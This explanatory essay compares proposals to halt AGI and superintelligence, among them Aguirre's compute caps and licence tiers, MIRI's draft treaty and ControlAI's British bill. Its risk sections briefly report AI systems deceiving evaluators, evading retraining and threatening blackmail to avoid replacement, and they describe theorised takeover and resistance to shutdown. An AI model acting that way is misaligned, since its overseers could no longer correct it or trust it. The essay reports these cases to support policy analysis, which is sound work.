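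Suppose a company trains a model that matches specialists in medicine, chemistry and statistics, and sells it to hospitals as an adviser. A doctor describes a patient, and the model suggests a diagnosis and some treatments. It is general and intelligent but passive, so a mistake reaches the patient only if the doctor acts on it. Aguirre would allow this system, under supervision. If a hospital then connects the same model to its pharmacy, rota and email, and instructs it to reduce deaths from sepsis, the model orders drugs and moves staff on its own. It is now autonomous as well as general and intelligent, and under Aguirre's scheme it would need the strictest licence.

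### Why he would stop at AGI

Unlike most of the petition's signatories, Aguirre could not accept AGI even if it never led to superintelligence, because he expects it to do great damage by itself. AGI could replace workers one for one, rather than making them more productive as tools do. He believes this is why companies want it, since wages are a substantial part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. He cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as machines take over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once machines take over too much, even though productivity keeps growing. This gives him a reason to stop at a particular point, which general worries about unemployment do not. However, wages could collapse before full AGI, since a system that did half of all office jobs at expert level might be enough. Even if AGI development is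 stopped, he expects many workers to lose their jobs over a period of years, and he suggests some form of universal basic income in response.

In his argument about power, he starts by assuming that AGI would obey its owner perfectly. A few companies or governments would then hold more power than anyone has today, and their rivals would anticipate this. He sees four ways a race between them could end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's capacity to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. To win, one side would have to finish first and also prevent nuclear-armed states from catching up. Those states would have strong reasons to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeded. This argument would hold even if the technical problem of controlling AGI were completely solved, because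 it requires only that governments believe AGI would be decisive, whether or not they are right.

He doubts that AGI would be obedient, though. Developers can train a system to behave well, but they don't know how to make it care about what people want. Almost any goal also gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In tests, AI systems had already deceived their evaluators and tried to evade retraining. In the interview with Clearer Thinking, he also cited Anthropic's report of a model that threatened to blackmail a developer to avoid being replaced. His example of ChatGPT refusing to help mix a poison is much weaker evidence of lost control because, as he acknowledges, its makers trained it to refuse.

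People could also gradually lose control to AGI with everyone's consent. A chief executive whose competitors follow AGI's good advice has to do the same, and eventually the executive's job is only to approve what the AGI recommends.

Finally, Aguirre thinks AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, because competition would push developers onwards and AGI could help design its own successors. He accepts that a few parties who controlled AGI tightly and felt no pressure to race might be able to hold it at that level, but he considers this unlikely in present conditions. He compares people controlling superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors, and supports the comparison with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. By his summary, a controller needs as many knobs as the system has ways to vary. That is too strong as a general rule. A driver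 steers a lorry with a wheel and a few pedals, although its parts can move in far more ways, because the driver only needs to control where it goes. Ashby's law therefore doesn't settle whether people could control the few outcomes of superintelligence that matter most to them. Aguirre concedes that the formal results in this area fall short of mathematical proof.

### Compute caps and their enforcement

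Aguirre would require developers to report the computation behind every model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second in operation, at first as good-faith quarterly estimates and later with cryptographic proof. He would also set two hard caps. No more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP could go into any output, including the training of the model that produced it, and no system could run faster than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. Nobody had trained a model with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP when he wrote. The total would include the training of any larger model that supplied training data, so a developer couldn't evade the cap by using an oversized model to train a smaller one.

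The cap on running speed is the more unusual of the two, and how tight it is depends on the system. *Keep the Future Human* roughly estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second to keep up with human thought, and the cap allows over 30,000 times that. But o3 made so many attempts at each problem that it would have needed around 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a person. The cap would therefore limit o3 to about human speed on those puzzles, while a more efficient successor could work much faster than people without exceeding it.

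Aguirre knows that better algorithms will make both caps less effective. He therefore wants an international agency to be able to lower them, and he expects the caps to provide more time rather than a permanent limit.

"Keep the Future Human" focuses on computing power because it is hard to hide. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Chipmakers could build in controls like those that let people lock a stolen phone remotely. A chip might stop working after a set amount of computation unless it received a new licence, or it might connect only to approved chips. It could also confirm its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that returns a signed message within a millisecond must be within about 150 kilometres of the sender.

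In his example of how to start, the US government asks companies to halt any training run above the cap, then negotiates an agreement with China and other countries that can make advanced chips. When Clearer Thinking asked about China, he accepted that the plan fails unless both governments conclude, for selfish reasons, that they could not control such systems. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also considers the supply chain a significant source of leverage and says that political will could change dramatically. But it is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, and even more so about international restraint.

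### Liability and licences

Laws take years to pass, so Aguirre wants to change liability first. Anyone who built or ran a system with all three properties would face strict liability and pay for the harm it does even if nobody can prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so every company involved would be responsible and they would have to divide the damages among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order a dangerous project to stop.

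A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability through a "safe harbour" by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or controllable. In the interview, Aguirre preferred this approach to detailed regulation because companies would remain free to build what they liked but would have a strong financial reason to build something safer. Liability would probably work best for harms that are large but survivable, because a company can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. Aguirre agrees that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for large-scale risks, and adds a system of licences in five tiers.

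| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | weak in all three properties | nothing | nothing |
| RT-1 | strong in one | nothing | possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | strong in two | registration | approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | strong in all three | official approval of a safety and security plan | guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, controllability, an off switch that nobody can remove |
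| RT-4 | also above either compute cap | prohibited | prohibited |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system's risk stays below an authorised level. The medical adviser in the earlier example would be in RT-2 as long as it only advised, and in RT-3 once it ran the hospital.

One of the safe harbours from strict liability has a loophole. It covers any model below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, provided the developer supplies credible estimates of the computation used. If better methods made it possible to train an AGI with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, its developer could escape strict liability on that basis alone. The developer would still need an RT-3 licence once that regulation exists, but Aguirre is relying on liability in the years before then.

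### How much of the disagreement is verbal

Aguirre writes that no human has the intelligence of full AGI, and that it would take a large group of top experts to match it. Many people would call that superintelligence. The petition's definition of superintelligence requires nearly the same level of ability. A machine as good as the best specialist in every field would outperform any individual person overall, and its speed and low cost would widen its lead. The two definitions differ only on the narrow range of systems that equal the top experts in every field without clearly beating them. Banning superintelligence in the petition's sense would therefore stop nearly the same projects as banning full AGI.

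Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at the level of the median human, which is only "weak" AGI on Aguirre's scale. Aguirre thinks such systems already exist and wants to keep them, so a reader who applied Genewein's definition to his call to stop before AGI would wrongly conclude that he wanted to ban them. The gap is larger between Aguirre's full AGI and Genewein's superintelligence, which has to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. The two camps would actually disagree about whether to allow systems between those two levels.

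Advocates who agree on the definitions can still disagree about why AI development should stop. Someone who fears only uncontrollable superintelligence would not object to an obedient AGI that makes most office workers redundant, provided that it goes no further. Aguirre objects to such an AGI because of its effects on wages and the balance of power. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* argues for stopping soon for a different reason, which is that nobody knows where the line to superintelligence lies. Better measurement could weaken that argument and allow more development, but it would not address Aguirre's objection.

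The law he proposes is also less strict than his slogan. Only the compute caps forbid anything outright, and he admits that a cap is unlikely to prevent a socially disruptive AGI unless it is quite low. Below the caps, a developer may build a system with all three properties if a regulator grants a licence. Since "strong intelligence" means matching experts, the licensed tier includes systems short of full AGI, which he elsewhere thinks people could perhaps manage. He expects the licence requirement to work as a ban for now, because no developer can currently give the guarantees it demands. It would then be much like the petition's prohibition, which also lasts until somebody shows that the technology is safe, except that a regulator would decide and public consent would not be required.

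### Lost benefits

An obvious drawback of stopping before AGI is that cures and other discoveries might take longer. Aguirre replies, as the Future of Life Institute later did, that tools can provide most of them. Medicine already has biologists and chemists, and they need better instruments. Training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, so the caps would not affect systems like it. He would also combine narrow tools with general models of moderate ability, under human supervision. He was still arguing for purpose-built tools a year later, in the institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026).

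AlphaFold is a favourable example, because predicting protein shapes is a well-defined task with a clear measure of success. Much valuable work has no such measure, and Aguirre conceded to Clearer Thinking that some specialised abilities may be hard to build without general ones. He said a machine could hardly learn to write good poetry without learning a great deal else about language.

If AGI does turn out to offer something that tools cannot, Aguirre thinks people should wait, because almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. This is persuasive for a short delay. But people who die of diseases that AGI would have cured never get those benefits, and their number grows with every year of waiting. How long a delay is worth it depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Aguirre considers disaster very likely on the present course, so to him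 even a long delay does little harm by comparison. For someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred thousand, the same delay could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Arguments about the usefulness of tools would not resolve that difference.

### Whether anyone can cap autonomy

The proposal works only if developers can build systems that are general and intelligent but stay passive. *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI* also argues that AI could have transformative abilities without being an agent, with humans supplying the volition. That may well be true of a model when a company first builds it, but keeping it passive is harder, as Aguirre admits in a footnote. He writes that pushing one of the three properties very far tends to raise the others, and that it may be especially hard to make a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous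 one. Elsewhere he gives a 90% chance that known techniques, combined with existing models, will bring agency up to human level. Programmers can already do much of this by wrapping a language model in software that feeds its answers back to it and carries out its commands.

He suggests that developers could deliberately weaken a model's ability to plan, or build "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Both would sacrifice some of the benefits he promises. The doctor in the earlier example is asking what to do, and a model that plans badly is unlikely to design good clinical trials. He also hopes for mathematical proof that a system has certain properties, such as a working off switch. Programmers can now prove such things about short programs, and he thinks AI may extend the method to the software wrapped around a model and perhaps to the model itself. But a proof about the wrapper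 doesn't protect against someone who copies the model and runs it without the wrapper.

Under Aguirre's rules, a system counts as autonomous if people can easily make it so, and regulators must assume that someone will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model. Applied consistently, these rules would move almost any expert-level general model from RT-2 to RT-3 as soon as its developer released it for anyone to download. A model kept on the developer's servers could stay in RT-2, but only if the developer controls what customers connect it to. The medical adviser would be legal as a closed service that hospitals cannot connect to their pharmacies, and the regulator would have to inspect the connections as well as the model.

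## MIRI's draft treaty and its limits on computing

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for about two decades, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would sign its fifteen articles first, and other countries would join later. The treaty has the same goal as the petition, but it also specifies what developers would have to stop doing, which the petition left open. Its main restriction is a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on training compute, a thousandth of the cap Aguirre had proposed eight months earlier.

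### Two definitions of superintelligence

In their introduction, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", much as the petition does, and AGI as systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains. Article II of the treaty instead defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond people that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". AGI is not among the twenty terms the article defines.

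These two definitions of superintelligence cover slightly different systems. An AI that designed viruses and ran cyberattacks better than any government, but wrote worse novels than people do, might meet the definition in Article II without being smarter than people at every cognitive task. The Article II definition is closer to what people who fear extinction want to prevent, but it can't be used as a test because nobody can safely check whether a system could destroy humanity.

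Under the draft treaty, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This means inspectors only have to count the operations used in training, and no tribunal has to decide whether a machine is superintelligent.

### Why the treaty would stop development before AGI

Scher and colleagues consider superintelligence the main danger, but they want to halt before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Such an AGI could lead to superintelligence too quickly for governments to react, and it would make the treaty much harder to enforce. If a finished model can invent better training methods, regulators have to supervise how people use models as well as how they train them. MIRI objects to AGI mostly because of what it would lead to, whereas Aguirre objects to AGI itself.

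The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine, one far beyond any human, could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The present version starts with a less capable machine, an AGI that can do an AI researcher's job.

| Step | Disputed? |
|---|---|
| An AGI can do AI research | Hardly, if "human level" means the level of a good researcher |
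| Research then speeds up | Only the size and duration of the speed-up |
| Superintelligence follows within months or a few years | Yes, more than any other step |
| Nobody can undo a misaligned superintelligence | Hardly, but people dispute whether it would be misaligned |

AI research is a cognitive task, so an AGI that can do all cognitive tasks can do AI research. But the median adult can't do AI research, so an AGI that only just met Genewein and colleagues' definition might not be able to either. Scher and colleagues don't specify which humans they mean. People also disagree about how much research AI can already do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) mentions several experts, including the mathematician Terence Tao, who think that AI agents contribute to frontier research but so far solve only the easier problems.

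MIRI's *The Problem* cites the board game Go as evidence that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Computers also have advantages that would remain at human level, such as transistors that switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. This is good evidence that AI won't stop at human level, but weaker evidence about how quickly it would move past it. A Go program can play itself millions of times and always learns who won, while an AI researcher has to wait for experiments on scarce chips, and the results are often ambiguous.

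The last step depends on how a goal-directed system would respond to interference. Like Aguirre, MIRI expects a capable system to resist being switched off. It also expects the system to resist changes to its goal and to appear harmless until it can win. A system that meets the definition in Article II could almost certainly cause an irreversible disaster, but whether it would have the wrong goals is much less certain. MIRI says its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, only 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything.

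### How strong the feedback is

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, predicts that each leading lab's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, as AI takes over research and engineering.

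These numbers measure activity better than discovery. An engineer who merges eight times as much code has not necessarily learned eight times as much about how to build AI. OpenAI's figure is hard to interpret without the starting share, since 100-fold growth from 0.01% would give only 1%. Self-reported productivity gains are about fourfold at Anthropic, but between 1.4-fold and twofold in METR's survey of technical workers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI building its own successors unaided as a possible future development that might increase the risk of people losing control.

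In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out when such gains would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up while the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. Their model contradicts Good's view that an intelligence explosion was certain once machines could design better machines, because each discovery may make the next one harder to find.

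They multiply three quantities. The first compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so the ratio is about 1. Another quantity is the effect of better algorithms on capability, which they measure on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests. They put it at 6.5, which means that a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points. The remaining quantity is the gain in research productivity from one additional point, which they estimate at roughly 9% since the launch of coding agents. The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

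$$1\times 6.5\times 0.09\approx 0.6$$

If researchers make training 10% more efficient, the resulting AI is 0.6 points more capable and raises research productivity by 5% to 6%, which eventually makes training more efficient by the same amount again. The next round adds about 3%, and the gains keep shrinking. For the gains to sustain themselves, each point of capability would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for this, though they think it has been getting stronger.

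That conclusion is fragile. The paper assumes threefold algorithmic progress a year, but one of the estimates it lists is tenfold. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the required gain from 15% to about 7%, below the present 9%. However, research effort may now be growing faster than the paper assumes, partly because of the AI coding that OpenAI reports, which would raise the requirement again. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

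Even feedback above the threshold could weaken and stop. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, so a thousand extra AI researchers might have to wait for the same chips. Some software is also close to its limits. A program that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can only become twice as fast. And AI might get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at medicine or diplomacy, in which case it would not be superintelligent under any definition that covers all cognitive tasks.

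Feedback below the threshold does not rule out superintelligence either, since companies keep adding staff and chips. The strength of the feedback matters to MIRI because it affects whether freezing chips and human research would work. While the feedback is weak, the freeze should make progress gradually stop, but once the feedback is strong enough, AI systems that remain free to do research could keep improving. The evidence doesn't establish that superintelligence would follow AGI within months, but the estimate is close enough to the threshold that counting on a slow transition would be unwise.

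### The limits and the models above them

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do. They chose to limit training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The table compares their limits with the estimated training compute of some well-known models and with Aguirre's cap.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or model |
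|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | monitoring begins |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | limit on further training of models that predate the treaty |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | limit on training new models |
| 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download |
| 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | GPT-4 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Aguirre's cap |

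Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before answering, took four times as much computing as the limit allows, and training GPT-4 took twenty times as much. People could keep using both models, because the ban covers only new training. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, from May 2026, says developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

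Developers would need permission for runs using between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They would submit their code, their data and an estimate of the computation to an international technical body, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Developers could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could also authorise runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

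To enforce these rules, governments would track chips from the factory onwards. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips in a declared, inspected facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week, running efficiently, to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and cheating while staying below the chip limit would take a long time.

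### Why the treaty also restricts research

Suppose governments enforce the compute limit perfectly but let researchers keep improving their methods. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is 20 times smaller than one of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the size of GPT-4's. At the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate, better methods make up a factor of 3 after one year, 9 after two and 27 after three. They reach 20 after about 2.7 years:

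$$t=\frac{\ln 20}{\ln 3}\approx 2.7$$

From then on, a legal training run could produce a model as good as one trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP using today's methods. That model would be much better than GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with 2022 methods. If methods improve sixfold a year, the wait is 1.7 years. Cunningham and colleagues list rates as high as tenfold, which would shorten the wait to 1.3 years. Their lowest rate, a 1.5-fold gain that applies to small-scale training, would lengthen it to 7.4 years.

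The limit on unmonitored chips would become outdated in the same way. With a threefold improvement each year, inspectors would have to lower it from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to a single chip after two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so after roughly four years the inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

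Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A secret discovery of that size could undermine the limits before anyone knew they needed changing.

Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers the design of faster AI chips and methods for training a model across many small sites. Governments would have to monitor some of this work and ban the rest, including teaching, funding and publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". But a compute limit alone would hold AI at its present level for only a few years, so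 restricting research makes sense if the aim is to hold it there for decades.

A bigger gap is that the draft leaves existing models almost unrestricted. The drafters chose this partly because, in August 2025, these models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, AI writes most of Anthropic's code. The drafters accept that AI capable of automating much of AI development would require controls on how people use models as well as on training. They don't specify how much automation would be too much, and a government negotiating this treaty now would have to decide.

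### Objections to the limits

The treaty would forbid anyone to train another model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which nobody calls an AGI. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the limit. A company that wanted a slightly better translation system could be treated as if it were trying to build superintelligence, because the treaty presumes that aim. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could be fatal. They chose a level at which they don't expect danger from current methods, to leave a safety margin in case some research evades the treaty's restrictions. They also note that the limits naval powers agreed to in 1922 forced them to scrap dozens of existing warships.

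An alternative would be to define superintelligence precisely and ban only that. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that many people want "a crisp definition", but he doesn't think there is one standard definition. He described a superintelligence as better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined. He compared the gap to the one between an average person and a mouse. His description sets a much higher bar than Article II does.

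Even with a sharper definition, enforcing the petition would mean stopping a project before it succeeds, and Bourgon finds it hard to tell where the danger zone begins. Scher and colleagues also prefer numbers because states argue less about them. A 1974 treaty, for instance, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. These are good reasons to use a number, but they don't support 10<sup>24</sup> in particular, which the drafters call a best guess. The drafters keep the definition of "AI" broad because a treaty that covered only machine learning would encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by some other method.

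Cheating is a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so governments could also interview many of them and offer asylum to whistleblowers. A country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site within 24 hours. However, the treaty's Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. This weakens the treaty where trust is lowest, although a refusal would look suspicious and both countries would keep spying on each other.

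Members could impose sanctions on a country that tries to build superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, launch cyber or military attacks on its facilities. MIRI argues that states might attack such a project even without a treaty, and that inspections and a procedure for settling disputes would make war less likely. This argument is plausible for smaller countries. But an attack on American or Chinese data centres would risk nuclear war, so the treaty could hardly restrain either of its two main members by force and would last only as long as both wanted the halt.

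Some people worry that so much monitoring would create a police state. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse some of these powers, but they think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that a taboo can partly replace surveillance. His example, which the 2023 letter also used, is the editing of inheritable human genes. Tens of thousands of people could do it, he said, but other scientists would ostracise them. The comparison is encouraging, but companies have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake in AI and nothing comparable in editing inheritable genes.

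The treaty would also have major drawbacks. Scher and colleagues expect it to mean losing useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and giving up America's technological lead. They consider this acceptable because no other industry would be allowed to run a 10% risk of killing everyone. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that the lost benefits weigh on him. He also agreed that governments had slowed nuclear power too much, an example of how restrictions on a risky technology can outlast their justification.

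A shorter pause would have smaller downsides, and some companies hope to use early AGIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues reply that those AGIs might be untrustworthy, and that any capable enough to solve the problem would also be more dangerous. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. They would rather prepare for a halt lasting decades, which governments could end early.

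The drafters admit that there is currently no political will for any of this. MIRI answers that the same is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and proposes starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then share information about their most powerful systems, and only later negotiate limits on training. Arms control has often developed in similar stages. But each year spent on the early stages makes the later ones harder, because as AI methods improve, governments would need to set a lower limit on computing.

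## The British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

MIRI wants the United States and China to act first and other countries to follow. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, has tried to begin with the British Parliament. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposes preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would first ban the most dangerous kinds of AI development, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems, and then set up international oversight that could survive rivalry between states. Scientists would wait until both steps were complete before working towards transformative AI that people can control.

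ControlAI has been briefing British lawmakers since November 2024 and had reached more than 150 by June 2026. It asks them to support a statement much milder than the plan. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* mentions warnings of extinction from Nobel laureates and company chiefs, praises "specialised AIs" for science and medicine, and claims that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". But it calls only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a lawmaker could sign it and still oppose a ban.

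There were more than 100 supporters by December 2025, according to California Insider, and more than 125 by 30 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That is equivalent to less than a tenth of the 1,300-plus members of the two Houses of Parliament, even though ControlAI's list also includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. But the supporters come from several parties and include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

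### The Lords debate of January 2026

On 29 January 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who thanked ControlAI for its support, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). His best argument was that Parliament could settle the rule for superintelligence before anyone could build it, as had happened with embryo research. In the 1980s the Warnock committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when they could keep embryos alive for only two. The comparison shows that early rules can work, but the embryo limit is measured in days, and there is no comparable unit for superintelligence.

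Lord Tarassenko used the distinction between AGI and superintelligence to argue for addressing AGI first, whereas petitioners use it to justify banning only superintelligence. He cited the "Levels of AGI" scale, on which AlphaFold is already a narrow superintelligence, but judged general AI to be still at level 1. He expected the next generation of models to reach level 2, which he called AGI, and wanted the government to start by consulting on how to regulate it. He considered a moratorium on superintelligence unenforceable.

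Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, did not commit it to a moratorium. She said that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use because they understand the risks in their own sectors. The AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 models for harmful capabilities. She said she couldn't speculate about new legislation. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had already objected to this approach, arguing that once a system surpasses human intelligence in every field, people will have lost control of it and rules about its use will come too late. He is right about such a system, but his argument gives no reason to stop regulating weaker AI by sector.

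The government had also pointed to the lack of an agreed meaning. In what appears to be a reply to another question from Lord Hunt, in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), it described superintelligence as "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable". In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister acknowledged similar uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence but added that the government must take the possibility seriously.

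### Superintelligence as a threat to the state

ControlAI's definition is an attempt to avoid that debate. Andrea Miotti, its founder and chief executive, describes superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* has the same wording. The amendment, a proposed addition to a cyber security bill, would have let a minister shut down data centres in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs supported it, but the government has since rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

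The definition rests on the argument that a state must not allow a force on its territory that it cannot control. An AI system that could overpower the police and the army would be such a force, whether or not philosophers would call it intelligent. Parliament would not have to decide how many cognitive tasks the system must master, or whether to compare it with a median adult or a top expert. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who took up the bill, told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

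ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would write this into law. It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. ControlAI had this draft online in May 2026. Press reports in September quote the definition with "capability" instead of "capabilities", so other details may also have changed before Sobel presented the bill.

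The bill's definition depends on what a system *can* do, so unlike most definitions by consequence, it can apply before any damage has happened. Like Article II of MIRI's treaty, it would cover a machine that is worse than people at many things, as long as it is dangerous enough. Its threshold is lower than Article II's, since a system could cripple the British state without being able to destroy humanity.

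The draft's definition of superintelligence drops Miotti's requirement that the AI act autonomously. A hacking program that did nothing until a hostile government aimed it at police communications might therefore qualify. The definition also leaves open whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or just one. If evading the police were enough, and a court interpreted "serious damage" broadly, some fairly ordinary criminal software could count as superintelligence.

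Whether a model meets the definition also depends on how well the state defends itself. A model that could disable the government's computers in March might be unable to do so in June, after engineers had repaired them, and would then no longer count as a superintelligence even though the model itself had not changed. This is odd as a definition of intelligence but reasonable in a security law, which is concerned with the danger at the time. However, a developer needs to know before training a model whether it will be legal, which is hard to predict without access to the state's secret defences.

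### The precursors

Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army, so most of the draft deals with what ControlAI calls "precursors" to superintelligence. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and for what purpose, as far as they know. Automated AI research would be a crime. ControlAI also lists four precursor capabilities, which the bill calls "precursor skills". The examples in the table do not come from the draft.

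| Precursor capability | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | break into computer systems or networks | an agent that finds a flaw in a hospital's network and exploits it |
| Human manipulation | persuade or deceive people into actions that foreseeably cause serious harm or endanger public safety, health or national security | a chatbot that talks lonely users into cutting off their families |
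| Acquiring money | obtain or control enough money, credit or income to buy infrastructure, services or staff | a trading agent that pays for its own servers |
| Developing high-risk technology | design, make, modify or procure weapons and other technology that puts the public or national security at substantial risk | an agent that designs a more dangerous virus |

In each case the system must have the capability "independently", meaning that it could use the capability without meaningful human direction. A system that could do so is covered even if its developer keeps a person in charge. The high-risk technologies include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm. ControlAI's clause on manipulation excludes opinions and other conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression, so a chatbot would not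 be covered just because it changed someone's vote.

Deliberately trying to make a system materially better at one of these things would be the same offence as trying to build a superintelligence. An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the model to be destroyed. It would be no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or was part of research for another purpose.

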